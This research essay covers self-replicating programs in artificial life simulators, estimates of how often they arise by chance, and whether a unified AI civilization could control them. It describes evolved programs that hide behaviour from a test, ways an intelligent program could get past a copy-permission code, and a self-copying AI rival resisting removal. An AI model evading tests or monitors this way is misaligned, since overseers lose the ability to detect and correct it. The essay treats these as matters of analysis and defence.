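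Origin tracing can identify the first replicator, as tracer tokens did in the Google experiment. But the tokens take up more space than the soup. The starting soup had 2<sup>23</sup> different tokens, so labeling each 8-bit byte takes at least 23 bits. The tokens also move only with copy instructions, so a BFF program that built its copy with `+` and `-` would leave the old tokens in place. They can't trace copying in SUBLEQ, which has no copy instruction.

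Cohen proposed a version that needs fewer resources and keeps a list, for each file, of the users who have affected it. A user whose name suddenly appeared on many lists would arouse suspicion. He saw that a virus could avoid detection by spreading slowly enough to stay under a known threshold. He was also surprised to find that none of the systems he examined even recorded who owned the programs that other users ran.

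Copy tests come closest to measuring replication, and Knierim and colleagues could use theirs to find replicators that never took over. Their requirement of five successful generations makes false alarms rare, but it also excludes unreliable copiers. Suppose a program copies itself in half its encounters, depending on which bytes its neighbour contains. It completes a chain of five copies one time in 32, so it has about a 0.2% chance of passing the test, which requires at least three of nine chains to succeed. Yet the program could spread quickly through a soup if the unsuccessful encounters left it intact.

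No test of behaviour alone can distinguish wanted from unwanted copying, so the owner has to decide in advance which copying is legitimate. Cohen noted that a compiler which compiles a new version of itself is a virus by his definition. He also sketched a virus that asks for permission, compresses the programs it infects and decompresses them when they run, and estimated that it could save more than half the space that programs occupied.

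### Selection acts on the test

Programs can also evolve to pass a test while keeping the behaviour it is meant to detect. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, includes one from Charles Ofria, one of Avida's creators. Ofria wanted to study how programs evolve to withstand harmful mutations, without the complication of programs also becoming faster at replicating. Whenever a mutation occurred, he had Avida pause and measure the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment. If the mutant was faster than its parent, Avida deleted it.

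Replication rates stayed constant at first, then began to rise. Ofria eventually found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The programs had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs, so the test detected no improvement and let them through. Back in the main population, where inputs varied, they replicated faster than their parents.

He then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the real ones. That helped, but replication rates still rose, because programs now performed the tasks that sped up replication only some of the time, depending on the random inputs. A program that did a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and about half of its surviving copies would later benefit from the task.

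Nobody designed either evasion. The test deleted the fast replicators it detected, so only undetected ones remained, and their descendants inherited whatever had hidden them. Any imperfect test will have this effect if the owner applies it repeatedly to programs that reproduce with variation. Such a test should be most reliable on a first replicator from random code, because it has no ancestors that survived earlier tests. Ofria's filter tested for faster replication rather than replication itself, but a filter that deleted every replicator it detected would favour programs that copied themselves only outside the test.

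Ofria eventually solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent in the real population, instead of relying on the separate environment. He removed any program that would have outpaced its ancestors. This was practical because Avida recorded every birth and he knew exactly which behaviour he wanted to remove.

An owner who watches the real population sees a replicator only after it has started copying. Cohen warned that a cleaned program can be infected again while the system keeps running, so the removal program has to spread faster than the virus, or the owner has to shut down part of the system. He suggested isolating a few users at a time and cleaning their files while everyone else kept working. If the owner can't tell exactly which files contain copies, they can fall back on deleting everything written after a certain date, including backups if the replicator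 had been inactive for a long time.

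## Estimating how many replicators a civilization's computing would produce

An owner who can't afford every safeguard would want to know how often replicators arise by chance. One way to estimate this is to sample random programs, estimate the chance that one replicates, and multiply it by the number of random programs that will run. The same calculation could cover all the computing a civilization ever does, but it would then rely on assumptions that often fail on ordinary computers.

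### From a count to a chance

Suppose that a language has D symbols and that N<sub>e</sub> of the N possible programs of some length replicate. Adami and LaBar define the information content I of a replicator from the replicator density, N<sub>e</sub>/N. The chance P that a random program replicates follows directly, and so does the expected number of replicators among n random programs:

```
I  =  −log_D (Ne / N)
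P  =  Ne / N  =  D^(−I)
expected replicators  =  n × P
```

I is roughly the number of symbols that must be right for a program to replicate. Among a billion random Avida programs of 15 instructions, 58 were replicators, so I = −log<sub>26</sub>(58 × 10<sup>−9</sup>), or about 5.1. The estimate of five necessary instructions comes from this figure.

The same measure also applies to other functions, for any sequence that performs a task at or above a chosen level. *Emergence of functional information from multivariate correlations* (Adami and C G, 2021) uses it this way and credits it to the biologist Jack Szostak. The result depends on the level chosen. If the Avida searches had also counted programs whose offspring could not reproduce, they would have given a higher density and a lower I.

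In principle, P depends only on the information content and not on the length of the program. If a string replicated whenever it contained the word "origins", it would need seven correct letters whether it was ten letters long or a thousand. Avida comes close to this:

| Length of program | Random programs tested | Replicators | Information content, in instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 billion | 6 | 5.8 |
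| 15 | 1 billion | 58 | 5.1 |
| 30 | 1 billion | 106 | 4.9 |
| 100 | 300 million | 17 | 5.1 |

Adami and LaBar attribute the initial fall in information content to the extra places where working code can sit in a longer program. Only one seven-letter string spells "origins", but 52 eight-letter strings contain it, because the spare letter can go before or after the word. There are only 26 times as many eight-letter strings as seven-letter ones, so the density doubles. The two suggest that the information content rises again at length 100 because a long program is more likely to contain an instruction that ruins the copying. The information content changes by less than one instruction across lengths from 8 to 100, which makes it a much better basis for extrapolation than length.

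### The biased typewriter

The 58 replicators used some instructions far more often than others. Adami and LaBar generated another billion programs of 15 instructions, this time drawing each instruction as often as it appeared in the 58. They found 14,495 replicators, 250 times as many. They call this method a biased typewriter, and estimate its advantage as

```
E  =  D^(L × (1 − H))
```

where L is the length of the program and H is the entropy of the mixture per symbol, which is 1 when all symbols are equally common. With L = 15 and H = 0.91, the formula gives 81. Adami and LaBar attribute the difference from 250 to two simplifications: the formula ignores combinations of instructions that work together, and it treats every position in the program alike.

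The formula also works only if the mixture of instructions resembles that of real replicators. Leaving out `h-divide` would lower H, but the search would find nothing, because every Avida replicator needs that instruction. A mixture taken from replicators of a different length is also much less effective. Among 100 million programs of eight instructions, uniform sampling would find about 0.6 replicators, while frequencies from 15-instruction replicators found about 16 and those from eight-instruction replicators found 230.

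Adami and LaBar had to find 58 replicators before they knew which mixture of building blocks to use. An accidental mixture might not help, and they expected the uneven supply of building blocks in real chemistry to hinder replicators in many cases.

### Densities in different languages

Languages have alphabets of different sizes, so they are easiest to compare in bits. A replicator that arises with probability P has −log<sub>2</sub> P bits. One Avida instruction is 4.7 bits and one byte is 8. The table combines the counts from earlier experiments with a further census, in which C G and Adami (2021) tested all 5.43 trillion Avida programs of nine instructions and found 36,171 replicators (*Information-theoretic characterization of the complete genotype-phenotype map of a complex pre-biotic world*).

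| Language and sample | Chance that a random program replicates | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Forth, one-byte copier | 1 in 256 | 8 |
| Amoeba, 16 instructions | 1 in 10,000 | 13 |
| BFF, byte mixture tuned by researchers | 1 in 94,000 | 17 |
| Avida, 15 instructions | 1 in 17 million | 24 |
| BFF, all bytes equally likely | 1 in 29 million | 25 |
| Avida, 9 instructions | 1 in 150 million | 27 |
| Avida, 8 instructions | 1 in 228 million (4.4 in a billion) | 28 |
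| RSUBLEQ4, if all 25 bytes must be exact | 1 in 10<sup>60</sup> | 200 |

Tuning the mixture made replicators about 300 times as common in BFF, a gain of about eight bits, or one byte. The biased typewriter gave almost exactly the same gain in Avida.

The first seven rows are based on searches that found replicators. The last row is calculated only from the hand-written program of Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, and it is far too pessimistic even for that program. The bytes at positions 7, 8 and 9, counting from 0, can have any value, because position 7 holds the target of a jump that the program never makes, and the program overwrites positions 8 and 9, its working space, before using them. The last byte controls when the copying loop stops, and at least 40 of its 256 possible values let the loop finish copying the program.

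This freedom makes working versions about 670 million times as common, which raises their density to at least 1 in 2.4 × 10<sup>51</sup>, equivalent to 171 bits. Replicators with a different design would raise the density further, but nobody knows by how much.

### From one program to a civilization

A replicator with an information content of log<sub>2</sub> n bits appears on average once among n random programs. So 10<sup>40</sup> random programs are enough to expect one replicator of about 133 bits, or between 16 and 17 exactly specified bytes, and 10<sup>50</sup> are enough for one of 166 bits, or just under 21 bytes. At these sizes, there is still a 37% chance of finding none.

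Whether a civilization would produce replicators by chance depends much more on the programming language than on the amount of computing. In a language like BFF, about 3 × 10<sup>32</sup> of 10<sup>40</sup> random programs would replicate, even without a favourable mixture. In RSUBLEQ4, the known replicator design and its variants would appear 0.04 times on average among 10<sup>50</sup> random programs.

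These totals are assumptions, but they can be compared with published estimates of future computing. *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?* cites a rough estimate of 10<sup>42</sup> operations per second for a computer with the mass of a large planet. Suppose testing one random program takes 10<sup>7</sup> operations, enough for BFF's limit of 8,192 steps at about 1,000 elementary operations each. That computer would then need a little over a day to run 10<sup>40</sup> programs and about 32 million years to run 10<sup>50</sup>.

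*Superintelligence 8*, a page from an online reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, gives his estimate that a civilization could perform at least 10<sup>85</sup> operations using all the matter and energy it could reach. In his derivation, reprinted on LessWrong as *How Big Is the Cosmic Endowment*, Bostrom assumes that a civilization surrounds every star it can reach with solar collectors and uses the power to run computers close to the physical limit of efficiency. He then multiplies the computers' speed by the lifetime of a typical star. A commenter there cites a much higher upper bound of 1.35 × 10<sup>120</sup> operations, which the physicists Krauss and Starkman derived from the accelerating expansion of the universe.

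Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, calculated how many bits a civilization could erase with the ordinary matter of one supercluster of galaxies. They treat the whole civilization as a singleton. Erasing a bit takes less energy at lower temperatures, so the total depends on how long the civilization waits for the universe to cool and how slowly it then computes:

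| Computing available | Operations or bit erasures | Random programs, at 10<sup>7</sup> each | Bits within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planet-sized computer for one year | 3 × 10<sup>49</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>42</sup> | 141 |
| Supercluster, with all matter used before protons decay | 10<sup>80</sup> | 10<sup>73</sup> | 243 |
| All reachable stars | 10<sup>85</sup> | 10<sup>78</sup> | 259 |
| Supercluster, computing at 10<sup>−8</sup> kelvin | 10<sup>93</sup> | 10<sup>86</sup> | 286 |
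| Supercluster, computing near 10<sup>−30</sup> kelvin | 10<sup>115</sup> | 10<sup>108</sup> | 359 |
| Upper bound from cosmic expansion | 10<sup>120</sup> | 10<sup>113</sup> | 376 |

The 141 bits in the first row are enough to specify a string of 30 letters. Adami and LaBar use the first 30 letters of Hamlet's soliloquy as an example of a string that a million monkeys could not type by chance within the age of the universe.

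Sandberg and colleagues consider 10<sup>93</sup> more realistic than 10<sup>115</sup>, because below about 10<sup>−8</sup> kelvin quantum effects, not heat, limit how finely matter can be divided into reliable bits. Near 10<sup>−30</sup> kelvin, a computer would also have to pause for 100 quadrillion years after each erasure. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, dispute the need to wait for the universe to cool. They argue that a civilization could already transfer its computers' entropy to other physical systems instead of the cold background of space. Their objection affects when the computing could happen more than how much of it there could be.

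The table mixes units, and 10<sup>7</sup> is a guess, but errors in either have little effect. If each program took a thousand times as much computation, the last column would fall by only ten bits. The most generous total is enough to match 47 exact bytes by chance. If all 60 bytes of SUBLEQ's replicator had to be exact and no easier design existed, chance alone would almost certainly never produce a replicator in that language.

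The same arithmetic applies to a permission code, a secret number that a program must supply before a service will copy it. A random 256-bit code is one of about 10<sup>77</sup> possibilities. The chance that any of 10<sup>50</sup> blind guesses is correct is about 10<sup>−27</sup>, and for 10<sup>40</sup> guesses it is about 10<sup>−37</sup>. The four largest totals in the table would allow more guesses than there are codes, so a civilization that used that much computing for guessing could find a 256-bit code. A 512-bit code would be too long to guess with any total in the table, and using one would take almost no extra resources.

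### Errors that make the estimate too high

The formula assumes that every program is a new random draw, but computers mostly rerun the same programs. A trillion runs of one spreadsheet program test only one string of code. So n should include only programs whose code comes at least partly from chance, such as those generated by an evolutionary search or altered by a memory error. If these made up one in a million of 10<sup>50</sup> runs, the reach would fall from 166 bits to 146. That would make no practical difference in BFF, where replicators need only 25 bits.

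The rules for memory matter far more. If programs can neither obtain new memory nor overwrite one another, the density is zero, however many programs run.

The formula also counts replicators that never spread. A planted copier took over only 22% of BFF soups, so fewer replicators would succeed than arise. If 10<sup>32</sup> arose, though, a 22% success rate would still leave about 2 × 10<sup>31</sup> successful ones.

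The formula overstates the chance of finding at least one replicator when a search tests related programs. C G and Adami found that the nine-instruction replicators form 84 clusters, and that most of the replicators are in one large cluster. If a search tests a million slight variations of one program, nearly all of them may lie in a region with no replicators. The average number found over many such searches could still match the formula, but most searches would find none and a few would find many.

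### Errors that make it too low

Ordinary software contains a lot of code that copies things, and a small change to such code is much more likely to produce a replicator than a random string is. C G and Adami measured the effect of small changes on Avida programs that already replicate. The most robust nine-instruction replicator has 225 variants that differ in one instruction, and 74 of them also replicate, which is about one in three, compared with one in 150 million random programs. None of the least robust replicator's one-instruction variants replicate, so the effect depends on how the code is written. Nobody has made the same measurement for backup tools or software installers, which copy files but not usually themselves.

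Operating systems and libraries also supply large parts of a replicator ready-made. Suppose a program is a series of calls to a library of 1,000 routines, and five particular calls in order are enough to find the program's own file, copy it to another computer and start the copy. A random series of five calls would replicate one time in 10<sup>15</sup>, so specifying the replicator would take only about 50 bits, even if the routines it called contained millions of bytes.

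The formula assumes that every necessary symbol has to be right at once, so improvement in steps could reduce the difficulty even more. In Forth, a one-byte copier came first, and copiers of whole tapes built on it. Suppose that a 166-bit replicator can arise in ten equal stages, and that each stage copies itself well enough to spread before the next appears. Each stage then takes about 100,000 attempts, for a total of about a million instead of 10<sup>50</sup>.

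The saving disappears if the early stages don't copy anything, because nothing then preserves them. No Avida program with fewer than eight instructions replicates, and nobody has found a shorter copier from which the 25-byte one in RSUBLEQ4 could develop. Researchers therefore have to measure the saving separately for each language.

The formula does not work when something intelligent is looking for a replicator. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues wrote the 25-byte replicator by hand, although billions of random executions had not produced one. They knew what each instruction did and could work out which bytes they needed. Any program that can reason about code has the same advantage, so the number of bits that chance would have to get right is almost useless for predicting how long it would take to find a replicator.

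A permission code is better protection against an intelligent program, because reasoning doesn't help it guess a truly random number. The program would instead look for a copy of the code in a log file, find a fault in the service that checks it, or persuade someone who holds it to approve the request. A longer code doesn't prevent any of these.

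## Whether a unified AI civilization would meet replicators it did not create

The rules under which a civilization runs its programs matter more than the amount of computing it does. The artificial life experiments ran under different rules, so comparing them gives some idea of which rules keep replicators and parasites out:

| System | Start | Memory | Shortest known replicator | Takeover | Parasites |
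|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tierra | Planted copier | Programs can run each other's code but not overwrite it | 22 instructions | Yes, from one planted copy | Evolved within a few million instructions |
| Avida | Usually a planted copier | Private | 8 instructions | Yes, from a planted copy | Only those that researchers wrote |
| Coreworld | Random code, or a planted copier | Shared and writable | 1 instruction | By mixtures of `MOV` and `SPL`, after a planted copier died out | None reported |
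| Amoeba | Random code | Shared and writable | 5 instructions | Replicators formed colonies | Yes, mostly of 2 or 3 instructions |
| BFF | Random bytes | Paired programs can overwrite each other | 4 bytes of copying code, in one variant | About 40% of long runs | None like Tierra's reported |
| Forth, paired tapes | Random bytes | As in BFF | 1 byte | Almost every run | None reported |
| Z80 | Random bytes | As in BFF | 4 bytes of copying code | Often several in a row | In one version, some programs used their neighbours' energy |
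| RSUBLEQ4 | Random bytes, or a planted copier | As in BFF | 25 bytes | Only from a planted copy | None reported |

The lengths can't be compared between rows, because one Avida instruction does far more of the copying than one byte of RSUBLEQ4. Avida counts as seeded because its users nearly always start it with a program that copies itself. Ofria, Adami and colleagues did this in *Evolution of Differentiated Expression Patterns in Digital Organisms* to study programs that run several threads at once.

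In every system where replicators spread, a program could write a copy over a neighbour or into fresh memory that the simulator supplied, and the simulator then ran the copy. Nothing, including Tierra's reaper, removed a program for being a copy.

A replicator needs to be short only if the first one has to arise by chance. The 25-byte RSUBLEQ4 replicator often spread quickly once experimenters planted it. Tierra's parasites had to run other programs' code to copy themselves, but replicators in Avida don't. Limited memory matters after a replicator has appeared, because its copies displace other programs only if they fill the memory.

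The column on parasites is the least reliable. The Tierra and Amoeba researchers examined individual programs, while the Google team in 2024 mostly measured the whole soup and could have missed parasites. The languages also differ in how much a parasite can gain. Tierra's first parasite left out 35 of the ancestor's 80 instructions, but a program that exploits a one-byte copier has no comparable code to omit.

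### What a single authority could change

A singleton in Bostrom's sense can prevent threats to its supremacy and control major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. It could still contain replicators that don't threaten its rule, just as a government can rule securely without eliminating tax fraud. Replicators could, for example, use a tenth of its computers. If replicators did overthrow the authority, it would stop being a singleton, so calling a civilization unified doesn't predict that it will stay unified. Whether it does depends on how it runs its computers.

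Control over resources is more useful, because it lets the authority change what selection rewards. Bostrom suggests that a singleton could avoid undesirable kinds of evolution by reshaping the fitness function of its population. Suppose that 1,000 different programs share a computer equally and one of them copies itself until there are 1,000 copies. If every program gets an equal turn, as in many of Ray's runs, the copies now take about half the processor time. If the copies have to share the original program's turn, together they get a thousandth of the processor time, the same as the original had alone.

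That rule requires a record of which program copied which. It also requires memory protection, since a replicator that overwrites another program could otherwise use its victim's allowance. An authority that runs all the hardware could provide both.

But not every singleton would run all the hardware. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, and a moral code that agents enforce on one another. Under a shared moral code, each adherent might own its computers and choose its own rules for memory and copying. Bostrom also thought wider use of cryptography might make a strongly centralized singleton harder to form. Cryptography would also limit monitoring inside a singleton, because an authority that lets its inhabitants encrypt their work can see how much computing they use but not what they compute.

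A singleton might create the conditions for replicators on purpose. Bostrom writes that a superintelligent singleton might use evolutionary algorithms to increase its internal diversity. He also suggests that a good singleton might maintain a variety of societies, because a singleton that goes bad has no rivals to correct it. Both policies would give programs more places to vary and compete. A singleton that imposed one strict set of rules everywhere would have fewer unplanned replicators but less protection against its own mistakes.

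### What error correction protects

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* that institutions could easily become so stable that only worldwide catastrophes or intelligent action would interrupt them. They reason that advanced AI could make it possible to store complex values digitally, error correction could keep them accurate for a very long time, and storing copies in many places would guard against large accidents.

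Storing extra copies of data can make errors very rare. Suppose a computer stores each bit several times and goes by the majority, and each copy has an independent one in 1,000 chance of being wrong. With three copies, the majority is wrong about three times in a million. With nine, it is wrong about once in eight trillion. The blog post *Increasingly bizarre typos?* describes a similar result for computation. If each component's error rate is below a threshold, moderate extra work can bring the overall error rate exponentially close to zero. The post adds that someone must first define what counts as an error, and that an AI would reach this accuracy only when it wanted to.

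Majority voting removes random changes from faulty hardware, because they rarely affect most of the copies in the same way. But a change made by a program with permission to write does not count as an error, so the system preserves it as carefully as it preserved the original. Perfect storage would not have prevented takeovers in the Google experiment or evolution in Tierra. About half the Google soups still had a takeover when the researchers removed mutation and fixed the sequence of pairings. Ray's *Ecology* reports that evolution continued in Tierra with mutation off, because parasites scrambled other programs' genomes.

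Accurate copying also helps a replicator persist. Koonin and colleagues describe the error threshold, a limit worked out mainly by Manfred Eigen and his colleagues. If copying is less accurate than this threshold, a successful sequence can't pass itself on reliably and the population collapses. Even a very long replicator would stay far from this limit on error-corrected computers. But its copies would be identical, so one fingerprint would identify them all, and they would not evolve ways around a defence. Error correction would therefore make replicators more durable but easier to remove, at least until they began to exchange code.

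The claim about stability also has an exception for intelligent action, so it would not cover a replicator that could plan. A well-run institution should survive a replicator that only copies itself, unless the replicator caused a catastrophe.

### Why uninvited replicators could be a lasting problem

A very large civilization's defences would have many chances to fail. If it ran 10<sup>40</sup> random programs in a language like BFF, about 3 × 10<sup>32</sup> of them would replicate. Defences that stopped all but one in a trillion would still let through 3 × 10<sup>20</sup>. Ordinary computing mostly reruns known programs, so the real number of replicators could be far smaller, but the defences would still need to work almost everywhere and for a very long time.

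The authority's rules would also directly govern only the outermost layer of software, because every interpreter, simulation or evolutionary search that an inhabitant runs is its own substrate.

Defences might also decay when nothing attacks. Koonin and colleagues cite an estimate that defence genes reduce microbes' fitness about as much as milder genetic parasites, such as transposons, do. On that estimate, a microbe that rarely meets anything worse would do better without its defences. A civilization's managers could likewise conclude that it would do better without a security check that had found nothing for a thousand years.

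The most worrying possibility may be a parasite on the civilization's own copying systems, because it needs no copying code. Suppose a service starts more copies of an approved program whenever the existing copies can't meet demand, as cloud computing services do today, and a fault makes each copy send 110 requests to other copies for every 100 it answers. Demand then grows by 10% each round, and the number of copies doubles about every seven rounds. The program resembles a Tierran parasite, although the service it exploits isn't a replicator. A fingerprint check would not stop it, because every copy exactly matches the approved software.

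Security systems could become hosts too. In biology, defence systems and genetic parasites have repeatedly taken parts from each other. Koonin and colleagues describe defences that use enzymes that once moved transposons around the genome, and parasites that use former defence components against their hosts. A security program that can read and repair every other program's memory has the access that a replicator usually lacks. If a parasite could make this program treat it as the correct version of other software, the program would spread the parasite by copying it during repairs.

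Distance would make replicators harder to control. If a civilization spans many stars, a replicator can travel between them as data at the speed of light, and a warning sent after it can never catch up. Each site would have to detect the replicator for itself.

### Why they could stay minor

A civilization that designs its own computers can choose rules that the experimental soups lacked. It can restrict copying to one service that requires permission. It could also, in principle, run some work on a machine like the universal automaton that Cotler and colleagues constructed, in which replication is impossible. Cotler and colleagues compare such systems to an organism that can read its genes but never copy them.

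A civilization may not need to prevent every replicator from emerging if none can spread. If it kept its programs apart, any number of replicators could arise, and it would lose only the processor time already allotted to each one.

The blocking experiments of Knierim and colleagues also tested something like a defence, although that was not their purpose. Limits on combining copied code stopped replicators from taking over, and the simulator could apply these limits without recognizing a replicator. The experiments are only a rough guide to real systems because a soup has no legitimate copying for such limits to interfere with, whereas a civilization distributes new software all the time.

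Monitoring would often detect a replicator early enough to allow a response. Going from one copy to a million takes 20 doublings, and going from a million to about 10<sup>18</sup> takes another 40. An alarm at a million copies would therefore leave 40 hours to respond if the replicator doubled every hour, but only 40 seconds if it doubled every second. An authority that limited how often any program could be copied would have more time to respond, even to a replicator it had never seen.

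Limits also deal with the fault in the demand service. If the service needed separate approval to start more than 10,000 copies of a program, growth would stop at that number, however many the copies requested. The same kind of limit works for interpreters, because parasites that filled an inhabitant's simulation could use only the memory and processor time that the authority had given the simulation.

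A unified AI civilization would not have to tolerate unknown code as cells do. A bacterium that keeps out all foreign DNA also keeps out useful genes that would help it avoid a gradual build-up of harmful mutations. A civilization can store its software without errors and write new programs deliberately, so it would lose less by refusing code it hadn't approved.

Organisms that can't get rid of their parasites mostly survive with them. According to Koonin and colleagues, a typical organism keeps several kinds in check with layers of defence. Some genetic parasites do their hosts little harm, others benefit them, and cells have often put parasite sequences to use. Vertebrates function although at least half of their DNA comes from such elements. This comparison supports the view that parasites would persist in a unified AI civilization but be tolerable. It is only partly reassuring, because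 we see only the lineages that survived.

### Wasted computing, corrupted functions and a rival for control

Wasted computing has the most evidence behind it, because replicators filled most of the available space in Tierra, BFF, Forth and the Z80 soups. A single program could also waste a lot, since the largest to appear in Tierra had over 23,000 instructions, according to the University of Delaware Messenger, enough to fill more than a third of Ray's usual soup. But these simulators made all their resources available to replicators, so the experiments provide little evidence of the share that replicators would get under an authority that limited each program's use.

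There is less evidence about corrupted functions, and most of it is indirect. *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* describes self-replication and problem-solving evolving together. Copying code and useful code competed for the same memory, so the pressure to solve problems favoured compact copiers. A replicator that overwrote working software would do more obvious harm, but the owners of a real system could restore the software from backups once somebody noticed. Unnoticed damage is more dangerous. Avida's programs evolved to hide their speed from Ofria's test, and a corrupted program could similarly keep giving correct answers whenever an inspector checked it.

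No experiment described here shows a replicator becoming a rival for control, and none could have. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* points out that the BFF soup runs on a fixed interpreter, so no tape could change the rules under which it ran. Tierra's programs also had no way to alter their simulator. Each experimenter had more complete power over the programs than a real government has over its citizens, so the lack of any rebellion is weak evidence about whether a unified AI civilization would face one.

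A rival would need to pursue goals, use tools outside its own memory and adapt when the authority responded. Tiny replicators would have to evolve these abilities while monitors looked for them. A rival seems much more likely to begin as a capable AI system that the civilization had built or trained, perhaps a daemon, which then started to copy itself. In that case, the unplanned copying would worsen an existing danger rather than create a new one. Bostrom's suggestion that a singleton might be perpetually stable depends on the singleton recognizing such a rival early enough.

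### Where the two sides differ

Both sides can accept that some languages produce replicators easily and that strict control over copying would stop nearly all of them. They disagree mainly about whether a civilization would want such control. That depends on what the civilization values, so experiments with soups can't settle it. A civilization that ran only approved programs would have little to fear from chance replicators. One that let billions of inhabitants write, evolve and exchange software would have places where replicators could live, and it might accept them for the sake of variety.

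They also disagree about whether defences would last. Koonin and colleagues give reasons why an evolving population loses defences it isn't using, but a singleton could store the policy of keeping its defences on with the same error correction that protects its other values. If Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are right, it could keep that policy for as long as it could preserve any information. It would preserve an inadequate policy equally well, so it would have to get its defences right at the start or be able to revise them, in which case it could also decide to remove them.

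The remaining disagreement is about how quickly unplanned replicators would gain abilities. If they gain them slowly, as they did in every soup, ordinary monitoring would probably deal with them while they were still only wasting computing power. But if one could quickly acquire the abilities of the AI systems around it, for example by copying their code or getting them to act on its text, the authority might not notice the replicator until it could already resist removal.
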